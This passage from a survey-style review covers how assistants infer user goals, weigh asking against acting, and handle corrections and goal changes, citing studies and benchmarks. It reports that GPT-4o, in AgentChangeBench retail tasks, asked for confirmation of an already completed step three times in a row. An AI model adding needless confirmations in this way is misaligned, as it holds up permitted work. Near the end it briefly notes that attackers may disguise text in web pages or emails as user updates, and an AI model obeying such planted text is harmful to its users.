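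- The goal model gives the probability that the goal has changed since the last turn.
- The history model keeps track of what has happened in the conversation so far.

The user model lets the system interpret the same words differently depending on context. "The second" is probably a date if the system has just asked which day to fly, and probably a flight if it has just read out a list of flights.

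The system can recover from a mistake without a special procedure because it keeps the less likely goals. If the user rejects Tuesday, the probability of Tuesday falls and Thursday becomes the most likely.

The number of possible goals grows quickly, though. With 100 destinations, 365 dates and 24 departure hours, there are 876,000 combinations. A system that tracks each slot separately needs only 489 probabilities, but it can't represent connections between slots, such as an airport that has flights only at weekends. Other systems track full combinations, but only the most likely ones.

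The system must also use these probabilities to choose its actions. Young and colleagues describe a framework for this called the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). It is "partially observable" because the system can't see the user's goal directly, and "Markov" because the next state depends only on the current state and the system's action. Designers attach rewards to outcomes, such as a bonus for a correct booking and a small penalty for each turn. The system then learns a policy, a rule for choosing an action based on the belief state, that maximizes the expected total reward over the dialogue.

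Finding the best policy exactly is impractical, because even a moderately sized system can have more than 10 billion states. Designers therefore compressed the belief state into 5 to 25 features, usually chosen by hand, such as the probability of the most likely goal. Even then, one training method needed about 100,000 conversations. It is hard to get people to hold that many conversations with a half-trained system, so researchers built simulated users.

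### When a question is worth its cost

A system needs no training to make a simple version of the choice between acting and asking. Suppose a wrong action carries a penalty of 10, a question carries a penalty of 2, and the answer always settles the matter. If the system is 70% sure the user means Tuesday, the average penalty for acting is 0.3 × 10 = 3, so it should ask. At 84%, the average penalty falls to 1.6, so it should act.

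In general, let *p* be the probability of the most likely goal, *W* the loss from a wrong action and *Q* the loss from asking a question. The system should ask when (1 − *p*) × *W* > *Q*, that is, when *p* < 1 − *Q*/*W*. Here the threshold is 80%.

The harm from a mistake depends on the action. Searching for flights on the wrong day might do only 1 unit of harm, so asking first is never worthwhile. Booking the wrong day might do 50, which raises the break-even point to 96% confidence. An assistant that is 70% sure the user means Tuesday could therefore search for Tuesday flights without asking, then check the day before booking one.

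A question is also less useful if the system may misunderstand the answer. Suppose the assistant is 70% sure the user said Tuesday and asks "Tuesday or Thursday?", but the recogniser is still only 70% accurate. The answer would either raise the probability of Tuesday to 84% or lower it to 50%. Thursday would never become more likely than Tuesday, so the answer would give the assistant no reason to change its plan. "Did you say Tuesday?" might work better. If the recogniser gets "yes" and "no" right 95% of the time, the chance of a mistake falls to 5%, and the total expected loss is 2 + 0.5 = 2.5, still less than 3.

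*When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) gave language models a choice between guessing and asking. The models built block structures from instructions that sometimes left out a detail, such as a colour. They gained 10 points for a correct structure, lost 10 for a wrong one, and could give up 5 points to ask one question. If the answer would remove all doubt, a model should ask whenever it is less than 75% sure of its guess.

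The charge for asking was necessary because in a pilot without it, the models asked on almost every underspecified trial. That is sensible when asking carries no penalty, and it shows that the models could ask when the task offered the option, though they seldom do in ordinary use.

### Inferring intent without a belief state

A language model takes in the conversation and generates a reply. Whatever it has inferred about the user is normally spread across its internal activity, rather than kept as a list of goals with a probability for each. This makes it much more flexible than a slot-based system. For example, it can respond sensibly to "somewhere warm where the kids won't get bored" even though nobody has defined a slot for boredom.

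But developers lose the belief state, which would let them see that the system gives Tuesday a probability of 70%, require 96% before any booking, and check that a correction had the right effect. They can ask a language model to state its confidence, but the answer is generated text and may have little to do with how the model acts.

*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) found that models can often recognize ambiguous questions but rarely ask for clarification when answering them. The study gave ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 1,000 factual questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for instance, has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 films. Most models could identify the ambiguous questions when asked to judge them, often 60 to 80% of the time. But when asked to answer the same questions, even the models most likely to ask for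 clarification did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous ones. Adding relevant Wikipedia passages made clarifying questions even rarer.

The gap may be smaller than it looks. Many of the models also labelled clear questions as ambiguous, so part of their apparent skill at spotting ambiguity may come from a tendency to overuse that label. The instruction to answer may also have discouraged them from asking. Even so, someone who saw only the answers couldn't have known that the model could identify a second interpretation.

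Coding assistants have similar problems. *ClarEval* (2026), a benchmark of how they handle ambiguous instructions, describes three kinds of failure. The assistant may silently pick an interpretation, for example by taking "clean up" to mean deleting every row with a missing value. It may invent a condition, such as that the data is already sorted. Or it may ask something too vague to help, like "Can you provide more details?"

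### How rarely assistants check

Clarifying questions, like Barbara's "have a car?" in Clark and Brennan's example, are one form of grounding. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) counted the clarifying questions, follow-up questions and acknowledgements that models and people produced in the same conversations. They took recorded dialogues from teaching, emotional support and persuasion, stopped before each turn by the teacher, supporter or persuader, and had a model write that turn instead.

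In one lesson, a student says she is the leader of her class, "like the president or mayor". The teacher asks, "Oh, like a head girl?" GPT-3.5, replying in the teacher's place, instead congratulates her on the responsibility. On average, the models' turns were 77.5% less likely than the human ones to contain grounding acts, such as checking what someone means.

That result comes from older models and staged replies. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) examined real chats with OpenAI models and with Bing Chat. Users asked for clarification in 6% of their turns and the assistants in 2% of theirs, and users asked nearly 16 times as many follow-up questions as the assistants did. In 45% of their turns, the assistants gave more than the user had reasonably asked for. This can cover several interpretations at once, but the user then has to find the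 right one.

The 2% figure is less of a concern than it first appears, because the comparison is with users, who have a different role from assistants. In a separate collection of conversations, people playing the assistant also asked for clarification in only 2% of turns. There was a clearer difference in how often users had to correct a misunderstanding, which they did in 18% of their turns with AI assistants and 3% with human ones. The human assistants mostly handled simple bookings, so the tasks probably explain some of this difference.

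Early misunderstandings also tended to be followed by more. In one of the collections, 12% of conversations showed a sign of misunderstanding at the first opportunity. After one sign, the chance of another on the next turn was 30%. The first misunderstanding may not have caused the second, because some requests are harder than others.

To find out whether an assistant could avoid this trouble, the same team trained a small model to predict from a user's message whether the user would soon have to clarify, correct or follow up. They used it to select 1,740 test requests. On average, existing models judged correctly whether to ask a question only 23% of the time. They were right in 96% of cases where no question was needed, but in only about 2% of cases where one was. When the team used the predictor to tell Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, when to ask, Llama's score rose to 54%.

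This probably overstates the benefit for everyday requests, because the test contains the cases where predictors of the same kind were confident and correct. Over a wider range of messages, the predictor scored only 0.61 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5.

Newer models don't consistently ask more. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), models followed a person's instructions about where to place pieces. With text input, GPT-4.1 asked for clarification in 1.6% of turns, GPT-5 in 23.8% and the later GPT-5.5 in 8.8%. With images, GPT-5's questions were reasonably well aimed. It asked in 22.3% of the turns where a human worker had placed the wrong piece, and in 11.1% of those where the worker had been right.

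Assistants may ask more questions when mistakes would do more damage. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports an Anthropic finding that on complex tasks, its coding agent, Claude Code, stops to ask questions more often than people interrupt it. A misunderstanding at the start of a long programming job can waste a lot of work, so asking a question is more useful there than when a chatbot is answering a trivia question.

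### Why training on single replies discourages questions

Many assistants learn from comparisons between individual replies. Suppose a user asks for a flight to Lisbon without giving a day. One reply lists Tuesday flights, and another asks which day the user wants. A rater who sees only these two replies may well prefer the list, because it looks more complete and the question becomes useful only after the user answers it.

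Shaikh and Gligorić's team found this preference in UltraFeedback, a collection of paired replies used for training. Questions appeared in 13.8% of the preferred replies and 18.4% of the rejected ones. As the team trained an open model on these preferences, the timing of its grounding acts matched people's less and less. Earlier training on example conversations had no such effect.

Telling a model to ask more questions is an imperfect fix. When GPT-3.5 was instructed to check its understanding, it asked follow-up questions in 42% of its emotional-support turns, up from 11%. That was too often, since human supporters did so in 28%, and the timing of its questions still matched people's poorly.

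Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, changed the reward instead. Their method scores a reply by how the conversation is likely to turn out:

1. The assistant produces several possible replies.
2. A simulated user, played by GPT-4o-mini with a goal that the assistant can't see, continues the conversation from each one for a few turns.
3. The system scores each continuation for success at the task and for how engaging it was, and subtracts a penalty for length.
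4. Training makes the replies that led to better conversations more likely.

If *m* is a reply, *c* the conversation so far, *f* a possible continuation and *g* the user's goal, the reward is the average score over continuations:

reward(*m*) = E[*R*(*c*, *m*, *f* | *g*)]

In one example, a user asks for a program that splits a text file into words. The original model guesses that the user also wants to convert the text to lowercase and remove common words. The trained model first asks about the user's preferences. A reward for immediate helpfulness scored the guess higher. The new reward scored the question higher because the simulated user's answer led to a correct program.

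Wu and colleagues then had 201 people each write a document with one of three assistants: the original Llama 3.1 8B, the same model with instructions to ask questions, or the CollabLLM version. They report that CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time people spent by 10.4% compared with the original. It was also 15.6% faster than the version with instructions, which some participants found repetitive.

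The satisfaction figure matches the percentage-point gap between the 56.9% of people who rated their document "very good" with CollabLLM and the 39.3% who did with the original. The average ratings differed much less. Microsoft, where several of the researchers work, reports in its summary, *CollabLLM*, that ratings improved over the better of the two alternatives by 0.12 points for the document and 0.14 for the interaction, on a ten-point scale. People also finished about two minutes sooner.

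The model still asked some unnecessary questions. Wu and colleagues tested it on a set of ambiguous and clear questions that it hadn't trained on:

| Model | Asked when the question was ambiguous | Answered when the question was clear |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.4% | 95.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.3% | 90.4% |
| CollabLLM | 52.8% | 72.3% |

Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how often users' questions are ambiguous. With the earlier penalties of 10 for a mistake and 2 for a clarifying question, and assuming that guessing at an ambiguous question fails half the time, CollabLLM does better than GPT-4o only if more than about 29% of users' questions are ambiguous.

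### Simulated users and real ones

Methods like this depend on the simulated user behaving like a real one. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 simulators bring the same 165 airline and shopping problems to the same customer-service agent. On a 0 to 100 scale of similarity to human users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7.

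The simulators were too easy to help. The agent solved up to 77.8% of the problems with simulators, compared with 63.6% with people. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. A simulated customer might open with a full name, email address and order number, while a person would write something like "Hi, I need help with a return under Sarah". An assistant that practises with simulators like these has little reason to learn to ask questions, because they have already told it everything. The people in the study were acting out written instructions, so customers with problems of their own may differ from the simulators even more.

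*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) also found a large gap between the behavior of real users and that of 24 simulators in coding and writing tasks. Combining simulators with complementary behaviors was a first step towards closing the gap.

The choice of simulator also affects the trained assistant. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small model, changing only the simulated user, and had 283 people compare the results. The copy trained with a language model playing the user beat the untrained original 51% of the time, which is no better than chance. The copy trained with a simulator that had learned from real users' messages beat the original 58% of the time.

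In a separate automated test, the realistic simulator helped most with creative writing and made no clear difference in maths or programming. This fits the idea that the simulator taught the assistant to follow what the user wanted rather than to solve harder problems.

CollabLLM improved on its original model by training with a role-played user, so role-playing can work. However, Wu and colleagues trained on narrower tasks and told their simulator to imitate the style of the user's earlier messages. Learning from real messages is not enough for every purpose either. UserLM-8B, a simulator trained on real messages, scored only 62.0 in Zhou and colleagues' comparison, apparently because it struggled to follow a detailed customer role.

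### Explicit models of the user or end-to-end learning

*Building machines that learn and think with people* (Collins, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should build explicit models of the user's goals, beliefs and limitations into an assistant. Developers could instead train ever larger models on human text and feedback and rely on an understanding of the user to emerge, but the paper argues that the result would probably be brittle. People can inspect and edit an explicit model, and an assistant that represents its own uncertainty can avoid acting overconfidently.

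One of their examples, a system called CLIPS, combines the older mathematics with a language model. A cook says, "Can you prepare the vegetables while I knead the dough?" The language model estimates how likely the cook would be to say this given each possible goal, such as making pizza. That estimate is the *P*(*o* | *g*) in Bayes' rule, and the system combines it with evidence from the cook's actions. Developers of slot-based systems had to build the part that estimates *P*(*o* | *g*) separately for each task.

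End-to-end learning trains one model to go straight from the conversation to a reply. The argument for it is that people's goals rarely fit a list. CollabLLM learned to ask about tone, software and much else without anyone listing them in advance. Explicit probabilities can also be wrong. If a system is right only half the time when it reports 70%, the ask-or-act formula will lead to bad decisions. But developers can find and correct this error by comparing the reported probabilities with what users turned out to want.

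Collins and colleagues acknowledge that explicit models carry their own risk, because a detailed model of what someone wants and believes could help others manipulate or monitor that person. They support their case with arguments and examples but do not directly compare the two approaches.

*When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) comes closer to such a comparison. Its method, BACE, leaves a language model unchanged and adds a small component that tracks the remaining possibilities and chooses whether to ask. The paper tests BACE on requests that could refer to more than one item, such as any of several jackets. BACE was better at choosing the right number of questions than language models trained with two standard reinforcement learning methods.

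Explicit beliefs work best when the possible answers form a short, known list, as they do in that test. Booking a flight is similar, because mistakes usually involve a few details such as the day, the airport or the passenger's name. An assistant could keep explicit probabilities for those details and ask about any whose probability falls below the threshold for booking, while a language model handles the conversation about where to go.

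## Keeping up when the user changes their mind

An assistant can work out what the user wants and still fall behind, because people change their minds. A user may fix a slip of the tongue, correct something they said five minutes ago, drop the whole plan, or discover what they care about only after seeing the options. How much of the earlier conversation still holds depends on which of these has happened.

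### Four kinds of change

| Kind of change | Example | Keep | Discard | Undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-repair inside a sentence | "Tuesday, no, Wednesday" | The rest of the sentence | "Tuesday" | Any search already running for Tuesday |
| Correction of an earlier statement | "There are three of us, not two" | The destination and dates | Fares and seats for two | A hold on two seats |
| Replacement of the goal | "Forget flying, let's take the train" | Names, dates and budget | The flight search and its results | A flight booking, if the user wants to cancel it |
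| Gradual discovery of a preference | "I'd rather not land at midnight" | Everything the user has said, and the options they turned down | The assistant's guesses about what mattered | Usually nothing |

Self-repair affects only a word or two, but the system has very little time to react and may misread the signal. For example, "no" withdraws the day in "Tuesday, no, Wednesday" but adds a condition in "Tuesday, no stopovers".

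When the user corrects an earlier statement, the hard part is finding everything that depended on it. For example, adding a third passenger to a booking changes the fares but not the destination. To know what to update, the system needs a record of which details each result was based on.

When the user replaces the goal, an assistant may discard details that still apply. Someone who switches from flying to taking the train shouldn't have to repeat their travel dates.

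A user who is discovering a preference is adding to their earlier request, not contradicting it. If they asked for the cheapest flight and then turn down a midnight arrival, they probably still want a low fare. An assistant that treated the refusal as a correction might start showing expensive afternoon flights.

Some remarks fit more than one row of the table. "Actually, Porto" could correct the destination or add a second stop to the trip.

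### Allowing for a change of goal

Suppose an assistant is 95% sure that the user wants to fly to Lisbon, and the only alternative is Porto. The user then asks a question that someone going to Porto would be four times as likely to ask. By Bayes' rule, the odds of 19 to 1 in favour of Lisbon become 19 to 4, so the assistant is still 83% sure of Lisbon.

This calculation assumes that the goal never changes, so a remark from the start of the conversation counts as much as the latest one. If the goal can change, the system should first allow for a switch since the last turn, and only then apply the new evidence. With a 20% chance of a switch in either direction:

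- Before the new evidence, the probability of Lisbon is 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.77.
- After it, the probability is 0.77 / (0.77 + 4 × 0.23), or about 46%.

A second question of the same kind would bring Lisbon down to 18%. The fixed-goal calculation would still favour Lisbon, at 54%.

The lag grows as evidence for the old goal builds up over a conversation. At 99.9% confidence in Lisbon, a fixed-goal system would need five such questions before it rated Porto more likely. If the system instead allowed for a 20% chance of a switch on each turn, its confidence in Lisbon would fall to about 50% after one question, because it would never start a turn above 80%.

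But few users change their destination every fifth turn, and a system designed for that rate of change will make the opposite error of treating a passing remark as a new goal. "Porto's meant to be lovely too" might also be four times as likely from someone who wants to go there. The system would then slightly favour Porto and might abandon the Lisbon search. Three turns of small talk, with no evidence either way, would also lower the probability it assigns to Lisbon from 95% to 60%.

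With a 2% chance of a switch, the probability of Lisbon is 77% after the remark about Porto. An explicit "make it Porto instead" is much stronger evidence. If someone who wants Porto is 200 times as likely to say it as someone who wants Lisbon, the probability of Lisbon falls to about 6%. A low switching rate therefore lets the system follow clear instructions without switching plans after every remark. Designers could raise the rate at moments when people often reconsider, such as just after they hear the price.

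When the two goals seem about equally likely, the assistant can ask, "Shall I look at Porto as well?" Unlike the older statistical systems, a language model has no setting for how likely the user is to change goals, so developers have to observe its behaviour to find out whether it responds to changes too slowly or too readily.

### Adding, revoking and committing

A system also needs a way to withdraw work that it has based on the old goal. In 2009, David Schlangen and Gabriel Skantze proposed a general model of incremental processing, in which a dialogue system works on small pieces of input instead of waiting for a whole turn. Each component passes on a hypothesis as soon as it has one, together with links to the hypotheses it came from. Three operations then keep the system up to date:

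- **Add:** the hypothesis becomes available to the other components immediately.
- **Revoke:** the component withdraws the hypothesis, and the others must reconsider whatever they built on it.
- **Commit:** the component guarantees that it won't revoke the hypothesis.

Speech recognition needs these operations even when the user never changes their mind. A recogniser may add "four" and then replace it with "fourteen" when the second syllable arrives. Here is how the same operations could handle a booking that changes midway:

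| The user says | Add | Revoke | Commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A flight to Lisbon on Tuesday" | Lisbon, Tuesday, a search for Tuesday flights | – | – |
| "no, Wednesday" | Wednesday, a new search | Tuesday, the Tuesday search and its results | – |
| "The 9:40 one. Yes, book it." | The 9:40 flight | – | Lisbon, Wednesday, the 9:40 flight and the booking |
| "Could we make it Thursday?" | Thursday, a request to change the booking | – | – |

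In the second row, the assistant relies largely on the links between hypotheses to decide what to discard. The Tuesday search depended on "Tuesday", so the assistant discards both and keeps "Lisbon".

By the last row, the system has bought a ticket and can't simply revoke it. It has to take a new action, such as exchanging the ticket, which may cost money or fail.

An assistant also can't take back what it has said aloud. If it has already read out a Tuesday fare, deleting the fare from its memory isn't enough, because the user may still be counting on that price.

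Some actions are easier for a system to reverse than others. It can easily drop a search, and a hold on a seat expires by itself. Cancelling a refundable ticket takes some effort, and a sent message or a non-refundable ticket is final. If there is a 5% chance that the user is about to correct the day of travel, buying a non-refundable €140 ticket right away loses €7 on average and saves only a few seconds.

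### Corrections in the middle of a request

*Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether voice agents act on what the speaker finally asked for. Version 2 included corrections only in scripted scenarios without real tool calls, according to *τ-Voice* (2026). Version 3 uses 100 requests that 12 people, some of them non-native English speakers, recorded in their own words, with hesitations, false starts and corrections.

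To fulfil a request, the agent must call one or more software tools, for instance to search for flights or cancel an order. The tools are mock-ups that respond instantly, so any delay comes from the agent. A request counts as a pass only if the agent calls exactly the expected tools with the right details.

| System | All requests passed | Requests with self-corrections passed | Tool called before the user finished |
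|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 60% | 58.8% | 10.8% |
| Gemini Live 2.5 | 49% | 47.1% | 17.9% |
| Gemini Live 3.1 | 54% | 35.3% | 16.9% |
| Ultravox v0.7 | 41% | 35.3% | 23.2% |
| Grok | 43% | 29.4% | 41.6% |
| Pipeline with GPT-4o | 45% | 17.6% | – |

Corrections barely affected GPT-Realtime's pass rate, but they cut the pipeline's by more than half. The sample is small, though. All the self-correction scores match fractions of 17, which suggests that GPT-Realtime passed only two more recordings than Gemini Live 2.5.

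In one request, the speaker changed the destination from Rome to Milan and the date from 1 June to 3 June. Gemini Live 3.1 searched for flights to Rome 2.3 seconds before the speaker had finished. The pipeline called its first tool after the speaker had finished, but it also searched for Rome. Lin and colleagues think the pipeline's speech recogniser had finalised the transcript before the correction arrived. Ultravox got the search right but talked over the speaker to announce an update to their passport number. Only GPT-Realtime handled the whole request correctly.

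The early search wasn't necessarily a mistake. If Gemini had searched for Rome, heard the correction and then searched for Milan, the user would have lost nothing. But the benchmark would apparently still count the extra call as a failure, so its pass rate doesn't distinguish an agent that guesses early and recovers from one that never notices the correction. Failing an agent for an extra call makes more sense when the tool books a ticket.

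Talking over the user and missing a correction are also separate errors. *A frontend-backend architecture for tool calls in full-duplex speech models* (2026) describes a system that often speaks while the user hesitates, saying things like "Okay, I am here." It keeps listening while it speaks, so its later tool call usually reflects the complete request. A turn-based version of Ultravox still did better on some measures because it waits until the user's turn is over to call tools.

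Later tests give less detail about corrections. Go and colleagues ran their full-duplex model on the same benchmark. The model passed 47% of requests, compared with 28% for MoshiRAG. It also interrupted 73.7% of the time, compared with 13.5% for GPT-Realtime. OpenAI tested GPT-Live-1 on spoken requests with self-corrections, but gave one combined score for self-corrections, pauses and hesitations.

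OpenAI opened a newer model, GPT-Live-1.1, to developers on 19 November. Users can interrupt it or add information at any point, according to the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 (*OpenAI開放GPT-Live-1.1語音模型 AI能邊聊天邊處理任務*, 2026).

### Corrections that build up over a conversation

People also change things they said several turns ago. In *Audio MultiChallenge*, Gosai, Vuong and colleagues (2025) collected 452 recorded conversations that test several skills, and 117 of them mainly test "voice editing". In these, speakers revise details within a sentence ("Let's make it four yuccas, hmm no six") and across turns, then typically ask for a summary or a new version that includes every change.

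Each model receives the same conversation and writes only the last reply. To pass, the reply must meet every criterion the contributors wrote for it, so a single outdated detail can make it fail.

Gemini 3 Pro Preview did best at voice editing, passing 49.6% of the conversations, compared with an average of 18.0% across all models and settings. Reasoning before replying seemed to help. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 43.6% with reasoning and 26.5% without it.

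These rates don't measure how often models fail in everyday use, because the contributors kept each conversation going until GPT-4o Audio Preview or Gemini 2.5 Pro made a mistake. Comparisons between models are more useful, but they may be unfair to those two.

Unclear speech explains only a small part of the difficulty. Gosai and colleagues transcribed the recordings and converted the transcripts into clean synthetic speech. With the synthetic speech, the average voice-editing score rose from 30.2% to 33.7% for models that replied in text, but fell from 14.9% to 12.9% for models that replied in speech.

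The models in this test receive each turn whole, so they can't act before a correction arrives. Under these conditions, a pipeline can do well. GPT-5, working from transcripts, passed 51.2% of the conversations that didn't depend on background sounds or interruptions, compared with 55.6% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which worked directly from the audio. These figures cover all the skills, not just voice editing, but they suggest that the pipeline in Full-Duplex-Bench v3 failed mainly because it acted on an early transcript, rather than because it used transcripts.

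Speech models have improved quickly on the benchmark as a whole. For spoken replies, Scale AI's *AudioMultiChallenge* leaderboard lists a pass rate of 20.4% for the August 2025 version of GPT-Realtime and 34.7% for GPT-Realtime-1.5. GPT-Realtime-2 reached 48.5% in 2026, according to *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*. OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* reports almost the same gain from GPT-Realtime-1.5 to GPT-Realtime-2.

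The best result required GPT-Realtime-2's highest reasoning setting, which is a poor fit for quick conversation. Even one setting lower, the model takes 2.33 seconds to start speaking, compared with 1.12 seconds at the lowest setting. An assistant might therefore reply quickly most of the time and reason for longer only when it has several changes to reconcile.

### Requests that arrive in pieces

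A user who discovers their preferences along the way can't give a complete request at the start. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when a request arrives bit by bit. They split 600 complete requests into pieces, covering programming, database queries, tool use, maths, table captions and summaries.

One maths problem began with "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" Later messages added that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, wants 60, and loses two to melting every 15 minutes. GPT-4o-mini played the user, revealing at most one piece of the problem per turn and choosing whichever piece best fitted the conversation. The model being tested could try to answer at any point, and the conversation ended when it answered correctly or the pieces ran out.

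The experiment compared this with two single messages, one containing the original request and the other listing all the pieces. On average, the 15 models scored 95.1% as high with the list as with the original, so splitting the request lost little information. Spreading the pieces over several turns reduced scores by an average of 39%. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, scores dropped with only two turns.

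The models' reliability fell more than their ability. Laban and colleagues ran every conversation ten times. The 90th-percentile score across those runs fell by only 16%, while the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100. Making the models' word choices less random didn't solve this, because one different word early on could still change the course of the conversation.

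The models often attempted a full answer too soon, filling the gaps with assumptions, and kept building on that answer after the user supplied the real details. They also gave too much weight to the first and last messages and too little to those in between. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better. Their replies were 33% longer on average, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions.

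The simulated user never changed their mind, and the pieces of their request were all consistent. The models failed to revise their own guesses, which they treated as if the user had committed to them. A real change of mind could be even harder to handle, because the conversation would also contain the old request in the user's own words.

A translation test supports this explanation. When each turn added two more sentences to translate, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini scored about as well as when they received the whole document. The new sentences didn't require the models to revise their earlier translations, so the trouble seems to come from revision and not simply from having several turns.

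All 15 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the 39% figure is a poor guide to current ones. Training methods such as CollabLLM are also meant to keep models from answering too soon, by rewarding questions that lead to a better result later. But the simulation was easier than real life in one respect, since the user always supplied everything the model needed by the end.

### When an agent's customer moves on to something else

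*AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025) tests customer-service agents whose users switch goals partway through. It has 315 tasks in banking, retail and air travel. Each simulated customer has one of five personalities and a list of goals, such as proving their identity, reviewing transactions and then disputing one. The customer moves to the next goal after four turns on the current one, after a helpful step, or when the agent asks if there is anything else.

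An agent "recovers" if it acknowledges the new goal and doesn't hand the customer over to a person. The task score gives partial credit for communication, correct actions and following the rules. These are the results for three models on the new airline and retail tasks:

| Measure | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline: recovered | 92.2% | 79.2% | 48.6% |
| Airline: task score | 59.5% | 69.9% | 40.0% |
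| Retail: recovered | 88.0% | 89.5% | 53.5% |
| Retail: task score | 50.7% | 79.6% | 51.3% |
| Retail: redundant tool calls | 89.1% | 65.4% | 66.5% |

Acknowledging a new goal is much easier than achieving it. In the airline tasks, GPT-4o recovered from goal changes most often, but Claude scored higher on the tasks themselves. Gemini often continued with the old plan for several turns. In one example of late detection, a customer says, "Actually, can we do something else first?" and the agent keeps listing transactions.

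The redundant calls suggest that agents also discard too much, since they look up the same order again when they already have the answer. But the measure also counts every call to the same function after the second, and some of those may be necessary.

Many of these shifts are milder than a real change of mind. A customer who proves their identity and then asks about transactions still wants the identity check to count. The simulated customers also often announce the change. The benchmark therefore provides less evidence about whether agents can abandon work in progress than about how well they move to the next item. The three models are also old now.

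### Changing the task while a model is thinking

Reasoning models can spend minutes on a problem before they answer, and the user may think of a correction in the meantime. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (Wu, Miroyan and colleagues, 2025) tests how models handle such corrections, using maths and programming problems altered so that a later update restores the original version. In one task, the model first reads that a jury gives scores from 0 to *y*, and the update changes the range to 1 to *y*.

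The researchers stopped each model between 10% and 90% of the way through its reasoning, inserted the update and let it continue. They mainly tested open models, because commercial services don't let outsiders insert text into a model's reasoning.

Accuracy often fell substantially, by up to 60% when the update came late. When the update came 30% of the way through, about 80% of the resulting errors involved what Wu and colleagues call "self-doubt", in which the model questioned whether the update was right, then went back to solving the old problem. It did this despite instructions to expect updates from the user. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, rarely had this problem.

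The researchers got much better results by following the update with a short passage in the model's own voice, stating that the model had verified that the update came from the user and needed to revise its reasoning. This removed the loss on two easier sets of maths problems and reduced it on competition maths and programming. Sending the update as a new user message also worked better than inserting the update alone, but slightly less well than adding the passage.

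Continuing after an update usually took less reasoning than starting again. In programming tasks, GPT-OSS-20B never used more than 110% of its original amount of reasoning, even when the update came late. Starting over at the 90% mark would have taken about 190%.

But the model hadn't verified anything, since the researchers wrote that passage for it. Some doubt is useful for an agent that reads web pages and emails, because it may come across text that an attacker has disguised as an update from the user. Only the software around the model should be able to mark an update as genuine, because it can identify which messages really came from the user.

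Users may also want to change the pace. When researchers asked models to answer faster, some stopped reasoning almost immediately on hard problems, and accuracy dropped by up to 30%. When the researchers cut off the reasoning, models sometimes continued it inside the answer, which could become ten times as long as usual.

### Steering an agent during a long task

Thinking Machines argues that in most real work, people can't specify everything in advance, so they need to be able to step in as the work proceeds. If the model in the conversation has delegated the task to another agent, the user's correction has to reach that agent too.

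Suppose a coding agent has spent an hour moving a program to a new database when the user sends a message saying to keep the old one. The software can stop the agent immediately, or it can deliver the message when the current step ends. Stopping mid-step may leave a file or a database half changed. Waiting avoids that, but the current step may be the one the user wanted to prevent.

How soon an assistant should act on a new message depends on the message. A preference about the layout of a report can wait until the end of a step, but "Don't send that email" has to take effect immediately. The software should block the email directly instead of relying on the model to read the message in time.

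Once the agent has the new instruction, it must decide which of its earlier work to keep. Some of the hour's work, such as a bug fix, may still be useful. The agent should reverse the changes that served only the new database, and tell the user about anything it can't reverse, such as a notice it has sent to customers. This is much easier if it has logged each action and the reason for it. Saved versions of the files help too, but restoring the version from an hour ago would also remove the bug fix.

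Maths problems don't test any of this, because a model that changes its answer has nothing to clean up. The results from Wu and colleagues are therefore evidence about whether an agent will accept a new instruction, but not about whether it will properly handle the consequences of the old one.

### Restating, restarting and confirming

A simple remedy is to repeat what the user wants. Laban and colleagues tried two ways of doing this. In one, every new message also repeated all the earlier pieces. In the other, the conversation ran as before, and a final message then restated everything. These are the average scores on four of the tasks:

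| How the model received the request | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| In pieces | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| In pieces, repeating the earlier ones each time | 65.3 | 61.8 |
| In pieces, with everything restated at the end | 76.6 | 66.5 |
| As one list in a new conversation | 90.9 | 84.4 |

Even with all the information restated in one final message, the models scored 14 to 18 points lower than in a new conversation. The earlier exchange, with its wrong guesses, apparently still affected their answers. Laban and colleagues therefore advise users to ask the model to consolidate everything they have told it, then start a new conversation with the result.

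That advice needs adjusting when the user has changed their mind, because repeating every message would repeat both "Tuesday" and "Wednesday". It is better to summarize what the user wants now, what they have ruled out, and what the assistant has already done. The user should check the summary, because if it includes an old goal by mistake, the new conversation will contain that goal without the later correction.

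The summary needs to include past actions, because restarting the conversation doesn't undo them. If it leaves out the Wednesday booking, the assistant may buy a Thursday ticket without exchanging the Wednesday one.

Restarting is also too disruptive for a minor correction. If the user changes only the day, the assistant can say "Wednesday, then" and carry on. This takes a second and gives the user a chance to object.

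Asking for confirmation protects better, but assistants can overdo it. In AgentChangeBench's retail tasks, GPT-4o asked for confirmation so often that it failed to pass on information the customer needed. In one of the benchmark's examples of this failure, the assistant asks three times in a row for confirmation of a step that is already complete.

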